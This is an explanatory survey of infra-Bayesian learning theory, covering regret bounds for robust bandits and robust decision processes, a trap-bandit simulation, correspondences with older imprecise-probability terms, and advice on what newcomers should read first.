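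According to Appel and Kosoy, most earlier work on reinforcement learning with robust decision processes assumes that each credal set is a ball around a known centre, such as the probabilities in a simulator, and that the training data come from that centre. They drop both assumptions, so the agent has to learn from the real environment which credal sets describe it. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies this learning problem for bandits, which are decision processes with a single state.

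## What have infra-Bayesian papers proved about learning?

An infra-Bayesian learner starts with a class of imprecise hypotheses and must act well without knowing which one is true. The main results are upper bounds on how much reward it loses while learning. Most of them concern **robust bandits**, which are decision problems with a single state, repeated for N rounds.

### Regret against a guarantee

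In each round the agent chooses an action, called an arm. A hypothesis H assigns to each arm x a credal set H(x) of distributions over outcomes. Nature picks any member of H(x), and its choice may depend on the arm and on everything that happened before. The agent sees the outcome y and receives a reward r(x, y), where it knows the function r. The best guarantee under H is

V(H) = the maximum over arms x of the minimum over p in H(x) of E_p[r(x, y)].

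The **regret** under H is N × V(H) minus the agent's expected total reward when nature makes the worst choices that H allows. An agent learns the class if its regret per round under every hypothesis shrinks to zero as N grows.

For example, suppose that under the true hypothesis, arm 1 has an expected reward of exactly 0.6 and arm 2 has an expected reward between 0.3 and 0.9. The best guarantee is 0.6, so an agent that always chooses arm 1 has no regret, even if arm 2 would have earned 0.9 in every round.

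As in the traffic-light example, a hypothesis is true if its credal sets contain nature's distribution in every round, however complicated the full environment is. Kosoy also describes a doctor who sets a patient's doses of several drugs each month and then sees which of three symptoms, A, B and C, occur. Five unknown numbers specific to each patient determine how the doses affect the probability of A and the probability of C given each combination of A and B. Symptom B depends on the patient's history in ways nobody understands, so the hypotheses leave its probability open.

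The doctor can still learn, however erratically B behaves. Suppose that under some treatment, and ignoring A, symptom C has probability 0.1 in months without B and 0.4 in months with B. She can estimate both numbers from her records. If she recorded only C, its frequency would mix the two probabilities in unknown proportions. This is why the agent in a robust bandit observes a whole outcome and not only a reward.

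With a small number of arms, older algorithms are enough. Exp3, a standard algorithm for bandits with an adversary, earns nearly as much as the best single arm would have earned against nature's actual choices. The best arm would have earned at least N × V(H), because the arm with the best guarantee would have earned at least that much. But Exp3's regret bound grows with the square root of the number of arms, so it becomes infinite when there are infinitely many possible doses. Other algorithms handle infinitely many arms if the reward varies regularly with the arm. Kosoy's results require only that the credal set varies regularly with the arm, and nature may choose erratically within it.

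### Optimism across hypotheses

The usual method for ordinary bandits gives each arm an optimistic estimate, which is its average reward so far plus a margin that shrinks as the agent tries the arm more often. The agent chooses the arm with the highest estimate, so it either gets a good arm or soon learns that the estimate was wrong.

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (imprecise upper confidence bound), applies this optimism to hypotheses:

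1. Among the hypotheses still in play, find the one with the highest guarantee V(H).
2. Play that hypothesis's best arm repeatedly, and keep the average of the outcomes.
3. Once the average is informative enough to narrow the set of hypotheses substantially, discard those that fit it badly, and start again.

The agent is thus optimistic about which hypothesis is true but pessimistic about what nature will do under it.

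One of Kosoy's examples has three outcomes, 0, 1 and 2, and outcome 2 has a reward of 1. Each credal set is a line through the centre of the triangle of distributions, and the line's angle is the arm plus an unknown number θ. If the line is parallel to the edge between outcomes 0 and 1, outcome 2 has a probability of exactly 1/3, so the guaranteed expected reward is 1/3, the highest possible. If the line passes through the corner for outcome 2, that probability can be anything from 0 to 1, so the guaranteed expected reward is 0.

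The agent guesses θ and plays the arm that would make the line parallel to that edge. If outcome 2 then occurs a third of the time, the agent earns what it expected, so it has no regret and need not change arms, even if its guess is wrong. If outcome 2 occurs less often, the average outcome lies away from the centre, and the agent can work out θ from the line through the centre and this average.

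The same example suggests why regret grows like the square root of N. The average of n outcomes typically lies within about 1/√n of its expected value. If the reward falls short by d per round, the agent needs about 1/d² rounds to notice and loses about 1/d in that time. A shortfall too small to notice in N rounds is at most about 1/√N per round, so it adds up to at most about √N over all N rounds.

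Kosoy proves a bound of this order, up to logarithms, for hypotheses that restrict the average outcome by linear equations. The constant grows with the square of the number of unknown parameters. It also depends on the scale of the equations and on the angle at which the sets of permitted averages meet the boundary of the set of outcomes. Shallower angles give a worse bound. Kosoy's lower bounds show that the dependence on both scale and angle is unavoidable.

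The restriction to equations excludes many natural hypotheses, such as "the average is at least 0.3". Kosoy shows that inequalities can be much harder to learn. For one family of half-spaces in D dimensions, regret grows at least as fast as N to the power (D − 3)/(D − 1), which is N^0.9 when D is 21.

Regret can also be much lower than √N. In an ordinary bandit, the gap is the difference in expected reward between the best arm and the next best, and a positive gap makes logarithmic regret possible. For imprecise hypotheses, Kosoy requires that whenever an optimistic hypothesis would lead the agent to a bad arm, the credal set that hypothesis predicts for the arm is at least a distance g from the true one. Nature then cannot imitate the wrong hypothesis, and regret grows only as (ln N)/g. The triangle example has no such gap, because all its lines meet at the centre.

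This bound improves on the earlier square-root bounds for some repeated zero-sum games with unknown payoffs, but only over very long runs, because its constant is large. The constant includes the number of pairs of moves raised to the power 17/3, which is about 2,600 for a game with two moves on each side.

### Which classes can an agent learn?

Appel and Kosoy replace the linear equations with arbitrary convex sets, and ask what makes a class learnable. Their answer adapts the **decision-estimation coefficient**, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for hypotheses without imprecision. Suppose the agent has an estimate M̄ of how the environment responds to each action. It chooses a probability distribution p over actions. Some hypotheses M make nearly the same predictions as M̄ for the actions that p selects, so playing p will not tell them apart, and p should do well under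 all of them. The coefficient is the largest regret among these hypotheses for the best choice of p:

dec(ε) = the minimum over p of the maximum over M of { max f_M − E_p[f_M(a)] },

where f_M(a) is the expected reward of action a under M, and M ranges over the hypotheses whose average squared distance from M̄ under p is at most ε². If dec(ε) is small for small ε, the agent can always find actions that either earn nearly the best reward or teach it something.

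Appel and Kosoy make three changes for credal sets. First, they measure distance in one direction, from the estimate to the nearest member of the hypothesis's set. If the estimate gives heads a probability of 0.5 and a hypothesis allows anything from 0.3 to 0.7, the distance is zero, because data that fit the estimate could never refute the hypothesis. Second, the regret term uses the reward that the estimate predicts, since the environment may not be the worst one the hypothesis allows. Third, they replace the sharp cutoff at ε² with a gradual one, so a hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance keeps half its weight.

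The estimate comes from an algorithm that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and the algorithm sets prices so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. A bettor with a true hypothesis tends to profit whenever the prices stray outside its credal set. Its wealth can't exceed the fixed total, so the prices can't stray outside the set for long. With 1,000 hypotheses, the sum of the expected squared distances between the prices and the set stays below ln(200,000), about 12.2, with 99% probability, however many rounds there are.

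Accuracy in this sense is not enough. Suppose that, under a true hypothesis, an arm's expected reward is at least 0.7, the arm yields 0.8, and the estimate remains at 0.9. The estimate never contradicts the hypothesis, but the agent keeps expecting too much. An additional, pessimistic bettor corrects such overestimates by profiting from them.

Together these results nearly determine which classes are learnable, meaning that an agent can keep regret to order N^c for some c below 1. The agent can learn a class if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and an estimator with slowly growing errors exists, but no agent can learn it if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε. The exact rates remain uncertain. For example, when the coefficient shrinks like √ε, the upper bound on regret is of order N^(3/4), ignoring estimation errors, and the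 lower bound is roughly √N.

Infra-Bayesian theory has a related definition for agents that live through one long history and discount later rewards by a factor γ, with rewards scaled so that their discounted total stays bounded. A class of causal laws is **infra-Bayes learnable** if some family of policies, one for each γ, has regret that tends to zero under every law as γ approaches 1. If a learnable class is countable and a prior gives each law a positive weight, the policies that maximise the prior-weighted average of worst-case values also learn the class. These policies minimise prior-weighted regret, so their weighted regret is at most that of the family that learns the class, and it also tends to zero. Regret under a single law is never negative, so it is at most the weighted regret divided by that law's weight. For example, if a law has weight 0.01 and the weighted regret is 0.0001,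 the regret under that law is at most 0.01.

### Robust reinforcement learning

Appel and Kosoy also apply their theory to learning robust decision processes, with a whole episode as one round. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode and N the number of episodes. Up to logarithms, they prove that regret of order

H√(S³AN)

is possible. Tian and colleagues had studied the equivalent problem of learning a game against an adversary in 2020, and their bound, as Appel and Kosoy report it, is of order

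H²(SAN²)^(1/3).

The new bound grows as N^(1/2) instead of N^(2/3). One factor of H in the older bound comes from scaling rewards differently. After adjusting for this, the new bound is smaller only when N exceeds about S⁷A, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10 states and 5 actions, the threshold is about 50 million episodes.

The proof uses partial hypotheses because the set of all robust decision processes of a given size is too complicated to estimate directly. Appel and Kosoy replace each process with a simpler one that has one recommended action for each state at each step and places no constraint on the outcomes of other actions. For the recommended action, the only constraint is that the expected reward plus some function of the next state is at least a certain number. If the original process is a true description, so is the simpler one, and low regret under the simpler one implies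 low regret under the original.

This result does not provide an efficient algorithm. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √N here is an open question. An earlier algorithm achieves this when the agent can see the opponent's moves, but Appel and Kosoy consider that assumption unnatural when the "opponent" stands for an unpredictable world.

### Running time

In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Vinayak Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm for one class of robust bandits. The arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations that relate the arm to the average outcome. The solution set of these equations must not be close to tangent to the ball of outcomes, for the same reason as in Kosoy's earlier bound. The algorithm's regret is of order √N up to logarithmic factors, which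 is the best possible rate.

The algorithm keeps a record V of the combinations of arm and average outcome that it has seen. It gives each arm x the score

the minimum over outcomes y of r(x, y) + λ × (how unfamiliar the pair x, y is under V),

and plays the arm with the highest score. This has the same form as the expectation-plus-penalty rule for prices, but here the penalty makes the agent optimistic, because it treats unfamiliar bad outcomes as unlikely. The agent keeps playing the arm until the average outcome is clearly unfamiliar, then adds it to V. This happens only about log N times. Each of these periods costs about λ, and each round costs a further 1/λ or so, for a total of about λ log N + N/λ. Setting λ to √N balances the two terms.

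To find the best arm, the agent must solve a maximisation with a minimisation inside it. Convex duality turns the inner minimisation into a maximisation, and a known polynomial-time method for quadratic problems with a fixed number of constraints then finds a close enough solution.

The problem becomes NP-hard if it is extended slightly, so that the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, the arms form a general polytope, or the equations include products of the arm, the outcome and the unknown parameters. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a class in which planning is easy but learning is hard. The simplex result is a serious limitation because the distributions over any finite list of outcomes form a simplex, as in the urn and soup-can examples. A particular problem of this kind may still be easy, but the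 general algorithm does not cover it.

Kosoy and Pathak report that they proved this paper's hardness results and a bound of order N^(2/3) mostly themselves, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved the bound to √N. AI models also drafted the appendix proofs over several rounds of feedback.

### The trap bandit

Aryal and colleagues tested an infra-Bayesian agent in simulations. In their main experiment on learning, one of two arms pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Safe worlds have no other payoffs, but in risky worlds the better-paying arm also occasionally yields −1,000. The reported figures imply runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of that loss each time the agent plays the arm. The arm's expected payoff is then 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per play, which is 9.6 less than the other arm's.

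The Bayesian agents start with a prior probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent has no such probability and assumes the worse of the two cases. Like the Bayesians, it has an ordinary prior over which arm pays more often. The table gives results for agents that always choose the arm they currently value most. Regret is measured against the best policy for someone who knows which world they are in.

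| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 0.99 | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

When most worlds are risky, a Bayesian with an accurate prior does exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. The Bayesian with the badly wrong prior keeps playing the trapped arm, typically until a catastrophe changes its beliefs. When most worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent plays the worse arm in about 99 of the 100 rounds and loses 0.4 each time.

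The Bayesian agent fails only if its prior is very confident that the world is safe. If the world is risky with probability q, then once the agent knows which arm gives a reward more often, that arm is worth 0.7 − 10q, which is less than 0.3 whenever q exceeds 0.04. A Bayesian who gave the risky world a probability of 10% would also avoid the trap. The experiment shows that the infra-Bayesian agent is safe without choosing q, but gets less reward than it could when the danger is absent.

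The other experiments involve little learning. In one, the reward probabilities of two arms may change every round within the intervals 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second arm, as would a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the permitted values. In another, the agent faces Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will not take the $1 in an open box. The agent knows how accurate the predictor is and correctly leaves the dollar when the accuracy is above 55%. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' regret still grows linearly, so the simulations do not test the √N bounds.

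### Is the benchmark too pessimistic?

An agent can have zero regret under an imprecise hypothesis and still earn far less than it could have, as did the agent that never tried the arm worth 0.9. Kosoy concedes that this notion of regret is weaker than the usual one, which compares the agent's reward with what the best fixed arm would have earned against nature's actual choices.

Appel and Kosoy reply that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that an agent with low regret under all of them earns at least about as much as the highest of their guarantees. If the class also contains the hypothesis that arm 2 always yields at least 0.8, and this is true, the agent has to earn about 0.8 per round. They add that a stricter benchmark can be out of reach. Tian and colleagues showed that, for some robust decision processes, regret against the best policy in hindsight has a lower bound that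 grows exponentially with episode length.

The reply is sound, but the quality of the guarantee then depends on the hypothesis class. In the trap bandit, the infra-Bayesian agent uses a single hypothesis that covers both safe and risky worlds, so its guarantee is 0.3 per round and it has no reason to look for more. If "safe" and "risky" were separate hypotheses, an agent with low regret under both would have to earn about 0.7 per round in a safe world, so it would have to keep playing the higher-reward arm until a catastrophe occurred. In a risky world, the first catastrophe would come after 100 plays of that arm on average, with an expected loss of 960. Over a million rounds that is less than 0.001 per round, so the regret is low even though a catastrophe is almost certain. A designer who can't accept even one catastrophe should keep both possibilities within a single hypothesis and accept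 the lower reward.

### Where does the prior come from?

Some readers object to putting a prior over imprecise hypotheses. If the truth is too complicated for the agent to assign it a probability, it seems odd that the agent can assign exact probabilities to partial descriptions of it.

Infra-Bayesians answer that even if the truth is outside the class, a useful partial description of it may be inside. One could start from an ideal prior over complete hypotheses that favours the simpler ones. These hypotheses are too many and too complex to compute with, so one would replace each with a partial description that the agent can handle, and give it the same weight. Infra-Bayesians also see the weights as priorities, since a complex hypothesis takes longer to learn and its regret should count for less. Anyone who still objects can use a set of priors instead.

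The regret bounds for robust bandits hold under every hypothesis in the class, not just on average over a prior, so the objection doesn't apply to them. The objection is stronger against an agent that must act before it has learned much. A complete hypothesis has many partial descriptions, and the answer includes no rule for choosing among them. In the trap bandit, leaving the probability of danger unspecified instead of setting it to 1% raised the median regret in mostly safe worlds from 0.4 to 39.6.

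## Which infra-Bayesian terms name older concepts?

Many infra-Bayesian terms rename or extend concepts from imprecise probability, economics and finance. In the table's last column, "authors" means that infra-Bayesian authors make the connection. "Definitions" means that the connection follows from comparing the definitions, whether or not the authors had the older concept in mind.

| Infra-Bayesian term | Older term | How close the match is | Basis |
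|---|---|---|---|
| Crisp infradistribution | Credal set | Same object on a compact space | Authors |
| Infra-expectation | Lower prevision | Same for credal sets, otherwise a generalisation | Authors |
| Dual ultradistribution | Upper prevision | Same for credal sets | Authors |
| Infrakernel | Conditional credal set | Generalisation, with a continuity condition | Definitions |
| Knightian mixture | Convex hull of a union | Same for credal sets | Definitions |
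| Total uncertainty | Vacuous model | Same on a compact space | Definitions |
| Semidirect product | Marginal extension | Generalisation | Definitions |
| Direct product | Epistemic irrelevance in one direction | Same for credal sets | Definitions |
| Supremum of hypotheses | Natural extension of their combined prices | Same for credal sets | Definitions |
| Constant-additive infradistribution | Convex risk measure | Same after a change of sign, apart from continuity conditions | Definitions |
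| Infraprior | Set of priors | Generalisation, since the hypotheses are imprecise too | Definitions |
| Imprecise or robust bandit | Stochastic bandit, repeated zero-sum game | Generalisation of both | Authors |
| Belief function (2020 sense) | Dempster–Shafer belief function | False friend | Definitions |

### Matches and near matches

Appel and Kosoy pointed out the first three matches when they extended the theory to all bounded continuous functions. They identified crisp infradistributions with both Walley's lower previsions and Shige Peng's nonlinear expectations. An ultradistribution is the optimistic counterpart of an infradistribution, and they took the dual of a crisp infradistribution directly from Walley's book. They wrote that earlier work on imprecise probability did not seem to go beyond the crisp case. Convex risk measures and variational preferences, from neighbouring fields,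 had gone further by dropping homogeneity, but neither allows measures with a total mass other than 1, which the infra-Bayesian update requires.

Readers have also drawn comparisons, some of them looser. *Imprecise Probability I*, a short forum post, treats an event's lower and upper probabilities as bid and ask prices in a market, which agrees with Walley's reading. One of its examples is a bet that may never resolve. Suppose A has probability 0.5, not-A has probability 0.4, and with probability 0.1 nobody ever settles the question, so neither bet pays. The bets on A and not-A are then worth 0.5 and 0.4, which add up to less than 1, as they might under a credal set. But the example uses only one distribution, and the missing 0.1 is the probability of a third outcome, not Knightian uncertainty.

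An infrakernel assigns an infradistribution over one variable to each value of another. For example, it might describe how many cats three people own: William certainly has two, Carl has some number other than two, and Amalie could have any number. This example is an ordinary conditional credal set. Infrakernels must also satisfy a continuity condition, which matters when the first variable is continuous. If a drug has no effect below a certain dose and an unpredictable effect from that dose upwards, the credal sets jump at the threshold, so they do not form an infrakernel.

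The semidirect product combines an infradistribution over x with an infrakernel from x to y. To value a function of both, one finds its worst-case value for each x and then applies the infradistribution over x to those values. Walley's marginal extension does the same with a lower prevision for one variable and conditional lower previsions for the next. The day-by-day calculation for the machine that might break down also had this form.

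In a direct product, the infradistribution over y is the same for every x. Nature may still choose the distribution of y after seeing x, so the order of the variables matters. Take two coins, each with a probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6. Someone pays 40 cents for a $1 bet on heads for the first coin, and the bet is void if the second coin lands tails. If the second coin comes first in the product, the bet is worth zero. If the first coin comes first, the bet is worth −4.8 cents, because nature can make the second coin more likely to land heads when the first has landed tails. The free product is even less restrictive, allowing any joint distribution with permitted probabilities for each coin, so the coins could match with any probability from 0 to 1.

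Natural extension reappears when an agent combines hypotheses that are all true. Suppose a ball is red, blue or yellow. One hypothesis gives red a probability of at least 0.3, and another gives blue at least 0.5. If both are true, "red or blue" has a probability of at least 0.8. Natural extension derives the same value as a price from the two bounds. A Knightian mixture of the hypotheses guarantees "red or blue" a probability of only 0.3. If the first hypothesis gave red at least 0.6, no distribution would satisfy both, and the combination would not exist. In Walley's terms, the combined prices would incur a sure loss.

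The names of these operations can be confusing because they depend on how hypotheses are ordered. Appel calls the combination a supremum, because it contains more information than either hypothesis, and calls the Knightian mixture an infimum. Kosoy prefers to order hypotheses by the size of their sets, which swaps the names.

Infra-Markov chains with crisp infrakernels correspond to imprecise Markov chains, and they have their own convergence theorem. It requires the distance between any two states' credal sets to be at most a fixed fraction, less than 1, of the distance between the states. The machine meets this condition with a factor of 0.4, because no point of either state's interval, 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5 to 0.6, is more than 0.4 from the other interval. So the gap between the lower bounds for the two starting states is 0.4 after one day, 0.16 after two and 0.064 after three. Unlike the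 theorem for regularly absorbing chains, which assumes finitely many states, this one also covers infinite spaces.

### Two meanings of "belief function"

In the 2020 posts by Diffractor and Vanessa, a belief function takes a policy and returns a set of distributions over histories, or more generally a set of sa-measures. In Dempster–Shafer theory, a belief function takes an event and returns a number between 0 and 1.

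Suppose the machine's owner must either run it for a day or service it. In the 2020 sense, this problem has one belief function, which maps "run" to the credal set in which the probability of a breakdown is between 0.1 and 0.3, and "service" to the single distribution in which that probability is 0.1. In the Dempster–Shafer sense, the problem has two belief functions, one for each policy. The one for running puts mass 0.7 on "working", 0.1 on "broken" and 0.2 on the set containing both states. The one for servicing puts 0.9 on "working" and 0.1 on "broken".

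This translation works because the machine has only two states. With three or more, a credal set's lower probabilities may not determine the set, and may not form a Dempster–Shafer belief function.

Diffractor and Vanessa introduced their belief functions to remove a redundancy in sets of environments. Suppose an agent chooses action 0 or 1 and then sees outcome 0 or 1. One environment always produces outcome 0, and another always produces outcome 1. Adding a third environment, in which the outcome copies the action, changes the set of environments but not the map from policies to sets of distributions, because whichever action the agent takes, the third environment behaves like one of the first two.

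The shared name is more confusing because both literatures also discuss how to combine and update belief functions. Diffractor and Vanessa mix belief functions by averaging them with prior weights, and theorems about Dempster's rule of combination do not carry over to this operation. Infra-Bayesians now call their version a causal law, as *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* does. But the Alignment Forum still lists *Belief Functions And Decision Theory* among the founding posts, so readers who begin there will meet the old name. In older terms, a causal law for credal sets is a conditional credal set whose condition is the agent's policy.

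### From "incomplete models" to "robust bandits"

Before 2020, Kosoy wrote about "incomplete models". The founding series replaced those posts and introduced the prefix "infra" for its analogues of standard objects in probability theory. Diffractor and Kosoy credited imprecise probability in their opening summary, but most of their technical terms were new. They also named whatever force picks the worst case "Murphy".

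In her 2024 thesis, Kosoy switched to the older vocabulary. She explains imprecise probability in a background section, uses the term "credal set", and defines regret using a lower prevision. She also mentions "non-unique prior", from Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 paper, as another name for a credal set. She replaces "Murphy" with "nature" or "the adversary".

The terminology then moved towards that of reinforcement learning. In 2025, Appel and Kosoy called a credal set an "imprecise belief" and a hypothesis a "robust model". They presented robust decision processes as the basis of their approach and mentioned imprecise probability in a footnote. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak returned to "credal set", crediting Levi with the name and Walley with the general theory. They said that "robust bandits" is a new name for the thesis's "imprecise bandits".

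The change of vocabulary was only partial. The thesis appeared on the forum as "Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits" and the 2025 paper as "Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory". Aryal and colleagues still used the terms "infradistribution" and "a-measure" in 2026.

The older terms became suitable partly because the later papers study a narrower object. The founding series needed measures with added constants, so "credal set" would have been the wrong term, but the bandit papers need only sets of probability distributions. The meaning of □X narrowed in the same way, from all infradistributions on X in the early posts to only the credal sets in the 2025 and 2026 papers.

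"Robust" can mislead too. Berger and Huber used it for conclusions and procedures that withstand errors in the prior or in the assumed distribution of the data. In a robust bandit, by contrast, the credal sets can be large, and the agent has to learn which ones are correct.

Kosoy and Pathak also see a credal set in the "smoothed adversaries" of online learning. Such an adversary may pick any distribution whose density relative to a fixed base distribution is at most 1/σ. If the base distribution makes ten outcomes equally likely and σ is 1/2, no outcome can have probability above 0.2. The lower expectation of a gamble is then the average of its five lowest payoffs. But here the learner knows the credal set from the start.

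### Concepts without a close older counterpart

The most distinctive infra-Bayesian device is the **Nirvana trick**, which represents an environment that responds to the agent's policy as a set of environments that do not. Each environment in the set contains a fixed prediction of that policy. If the agent ever acts against the prediction, it receives an extremely high or infinite reward, called Nirvana, so the worst case is always an environment whose prediction is correct.

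In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, an open box contains $1, and a closed box contains $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only the closed box.

| Choice | Predictor expects closed box only | Predictor expects both boxes | Worst case without Nirvana | Worst case with Nirvana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed box only | $10 | $0 | $0 | $10 |
| Both boxes | $11 | $1 | $1 | $1 |

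The $0 and $11 outcomes occur only if the prediction is wrong. Nirvana replaces both with a reward too high to be the worst case, so the agent takes only the closed box.

Infinite rewards work only if policies are deterministic. If the agent tossed a coin to decide, either prediction would be wrong half the time, and the agent's expected reward would be infinite in both environments. Diffractor and Vanessa also proposed a version in which Nirvana gives a reward of 1 forever. This version is more elegant and closer to learning theory, but it covers fewer decision problems.

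A-measures also seem to have no close older counterpart as a state of belief, although Gilboa and Schmeidler already had the update rule that a-measures support. One example is the cohomogeneous infradistribution, in which λ + b = 1 at every minimal point. The constant b acts as the probability that the experiment never starts and the agent receives 1. Updating preserves λ + b = 1 when the excluded branch pays 1, the best possible payoff for utilities between 0 and 1. The version of the rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured also assumes the best possible payoff on the excluded branch.

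The regret bounds are closest to work in learning theory rather than in Walley's tradition, which is about how to update a set of priors on evidence. Kosoy and Pathak cite work on repeated games with unknown payoffs and on classification in which each hypothesis gives a set of acceptable labels and the learner has to guess any one of them. They regard robust bandits as the same idea applied to bandits.

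### Older tools that infra-Bayesian work leaves aside

Besides finitely additive measures, the main infra-Bayesian papers leave several other parts of the older theory unused:

- **Desirable gambles.** The infra-Bayesian update is undefined when the observation makes no difference to the agent's worst-case value. Sets of desirable gambles could still tell the agent what to do, as they did for Ann and Beth if the ball turned out not to be red.
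- **Strong independence.** The direct product is too cautious for two physically unconnected coins. One can express strong independence as a Knightian mixture of ordinary products, but then nature's choices at the two coins are linked, and taking the worst case one coin at a time no longer gives exact bounds.
- **Capacities.** If a credal set is the core of a 2-monotone capacity, the Choquet integral gives its lower expectations without an optimisation. Restricting hypotheses to such sets would make policies cheaper to evaluate, but would exclude hypotheses that fix an average, such as those for the traffic lights.
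- **Rules that permit several acts.** Maximality and E-admissibility would show a designer where a hypothesis leaves the choice open, even if the agent then used maximin to settle it.
- **Near-ignorant priors.** An infraprior replaces the usual single prior over hypotheses with a set of priors, and Kosoy notes that the resulting notion of regret includes both prior-weighted and worst-case regret as special cases. Walley's near-ignorant models lie between these extremes, so they are natural candidates for an infraprior.

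## Should a newcomer study imprecise probability first, and from what?

Someone who wants to read infra-Bayesian papers should probably first learn a small part of imprecise probability: credal sets, lower expectations, the maximin rule and how updating every prior can make an agent abandon its original plan. The rest can wait until it is needed. This part should take days to learn, whereas the whole theory takes months. This advice is a judgement, since nobody seems to have measured whether starting with the older theory helps people understand infra-Bayesianism sooner, and first-hand accounts are scarce.

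### Arguments for and against starting there

The best reason to begin with credal sets is that recent infra-Bayesian papers use them to define hypotheses. A reader who knows what a credal set is can understand the statements of the main regret bounds without knowing what an a-measure is. Credal sets also come up in projects that newcomers may work on. *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (Kosoy, 2025) lists nine examples of likely project topics, two of which mention credal sets.

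Knowing the older literature can also prevent mistakes about what is new, such as thinking that nobody had a dynamically consistent update rule before infra-Bayesianism. A newcomer who had read only Walley's book would not know about Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 rule, because the book came out two years earlier. Reading a few economics papers would correct this mistake, but reading a textbook on imprecise probability may not.

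The main argument for starting elsewhere is what Kosoy tells newcomers to read. Her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* covers the wider research programme to which infra-Bayesianism belongs. It includes the first four chapters of Kreyszig's textbook on functional analysis, chapters 4 to 6 of Durrett's on probability, and four of the eight parts of Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms*. It also includes papers on reinforcement learning theory and has a separate heading for robust and infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning. None of the books listed under general mathematics or AI theory is about imprecise probability.

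This omission is only weak evidence that she thinks the older theory unhelpful. She warns that many entries may not be the best sources and that she has not read all of them in full. She may also expect anyone who can follow Kreyszig to pick up credal sets along the way. Her agenda does draw on imprecise probability, along with learning theory, control theory and algorithmic information theory, according to the *Agent Foundations* page of MATS, a research training programme for which she mentors.

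Her requirements for mentorship support the same conclusion as the reading list. For the 2025 programme, she wanted people with a strong background in mathematics who had already proved non-trivial original theorems, and she planned to send them a test of several mathematical problems. She did not require knowledge of imprecise probability. The programme did not run because it lacked funding. Her requirements for the 2026 fellows were much the same, with extra credit for familiarity with the fields on the reading list, and she described the typical applicant as a doctoral student or postdoc in mathematics or computer science. An applicant with a month to prepare would do better to study bandits than to read Walley on imprecise probability.

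Kosoy came to the subject from learning theory. In a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast (episode 14), she described infra-Bayesianism as a way to analyse reinforcement learning algorithms without assuming realizability. She thinks the main novelty is combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory, which also suggests that a newcomer needs both, and reinforcement learning theory takes longer to learn.

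In *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, adamShimi (2021) found the founding posts very dense and hard to understand fully, and attributed this more to the complexity of the theory than to a lack of intuitive explanation. A reader who already knew credal sets would have had one less new idea to learn, but would still have needed the advanced mathematics.

Readers' questions about the credal-set part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Brittany Gelb's 2025 series, suggest something similar. They asked about the topology of the space of policies, the definition of regret, and why one would put a prior over imprecise hypotheses. The definition of a credal set seems to have given them less trouble. But these readers knew enough mathematics to get that far, so their questions are weak evidence of where others give up.

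Gelb's series begins with the motivation and then covers ordinary reinforcement learning theory. Part three explains credal sets from scratch, part four covers robust decision processes, and part five goes beyond credal sets. A reader who takes the series in order therefore does not strictly need to study imprecise probability first. Some practice with it still helps, because the definitions of causal law, regret and learnability come soon after that of a credal set, and they are easier to follow for someone who has already computed a few lower expectations by hand.

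How much the older theory helps also depends on the branch of infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy has said it is unclear how general infradistributions need to be. Her early work on learning pointed to a class even narrower than credal sets. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which extends the theory to agents that reason about a physical world they are part of, seemed to work better with cohomogeneous infradistributions, most of which are not credal sets. Someone who wants to work on physicalism will therefore need more than the textbooks sooner than someone who wants to prove regret bounds.

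### Books and surveys

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on imprecise probabilities is the easiest starting point for most people. It requires little more than elementary probability and explains well the reasons for using sets of probabilities and the objections to them, including dilation and belief inertia. It is less useful for learning to calculate. A reader interested only in learning algorithms can skim the debate about what rational belief requires.

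Miranda's survey is better for someone comfortable with proofs. It starts with betting prices and moves through coherence and natural extension to credal sets, with small numerical examples such as Jack's game show. The reader can leave its treatment of conditional prices for later, especially the case where the observed event has lower probability zero, because infra-Bayesian updating works differently.

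Beyond these, three books are worth considering. *Introduction to Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), edited by Thomas Augustin and colleagues, is the best general one. Members of the Society for Imprecise Probabilities: Theories and Applications (SIPTA) wrote it because the field lacked an accessible overview, according to the society's *Documentation* page. Nobody needs to read it straight through. The book's *Guide to the reader*, available as an extract from O'Reilly, gives separate reading orders for mathematicians interested in foundations, for people in statistics and machine learning, and for applied modellers.

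The chapters to read for infra-Bayesianism are those on lower previsions and on decision making (chapter 8). In *Slides, lecture videos, etc* (2022), Ryan Martin, who taught a course on imprecise probability at North Carolina State University, recommends chapter 8 to students for its numerical treatment of Ellsberg's paradox, and chapters 7 and 10 for the imprecise Dirichlet model. Most infra-Bayesian readers can skip chapters 7 and 10, along with those on engineering and reliability.

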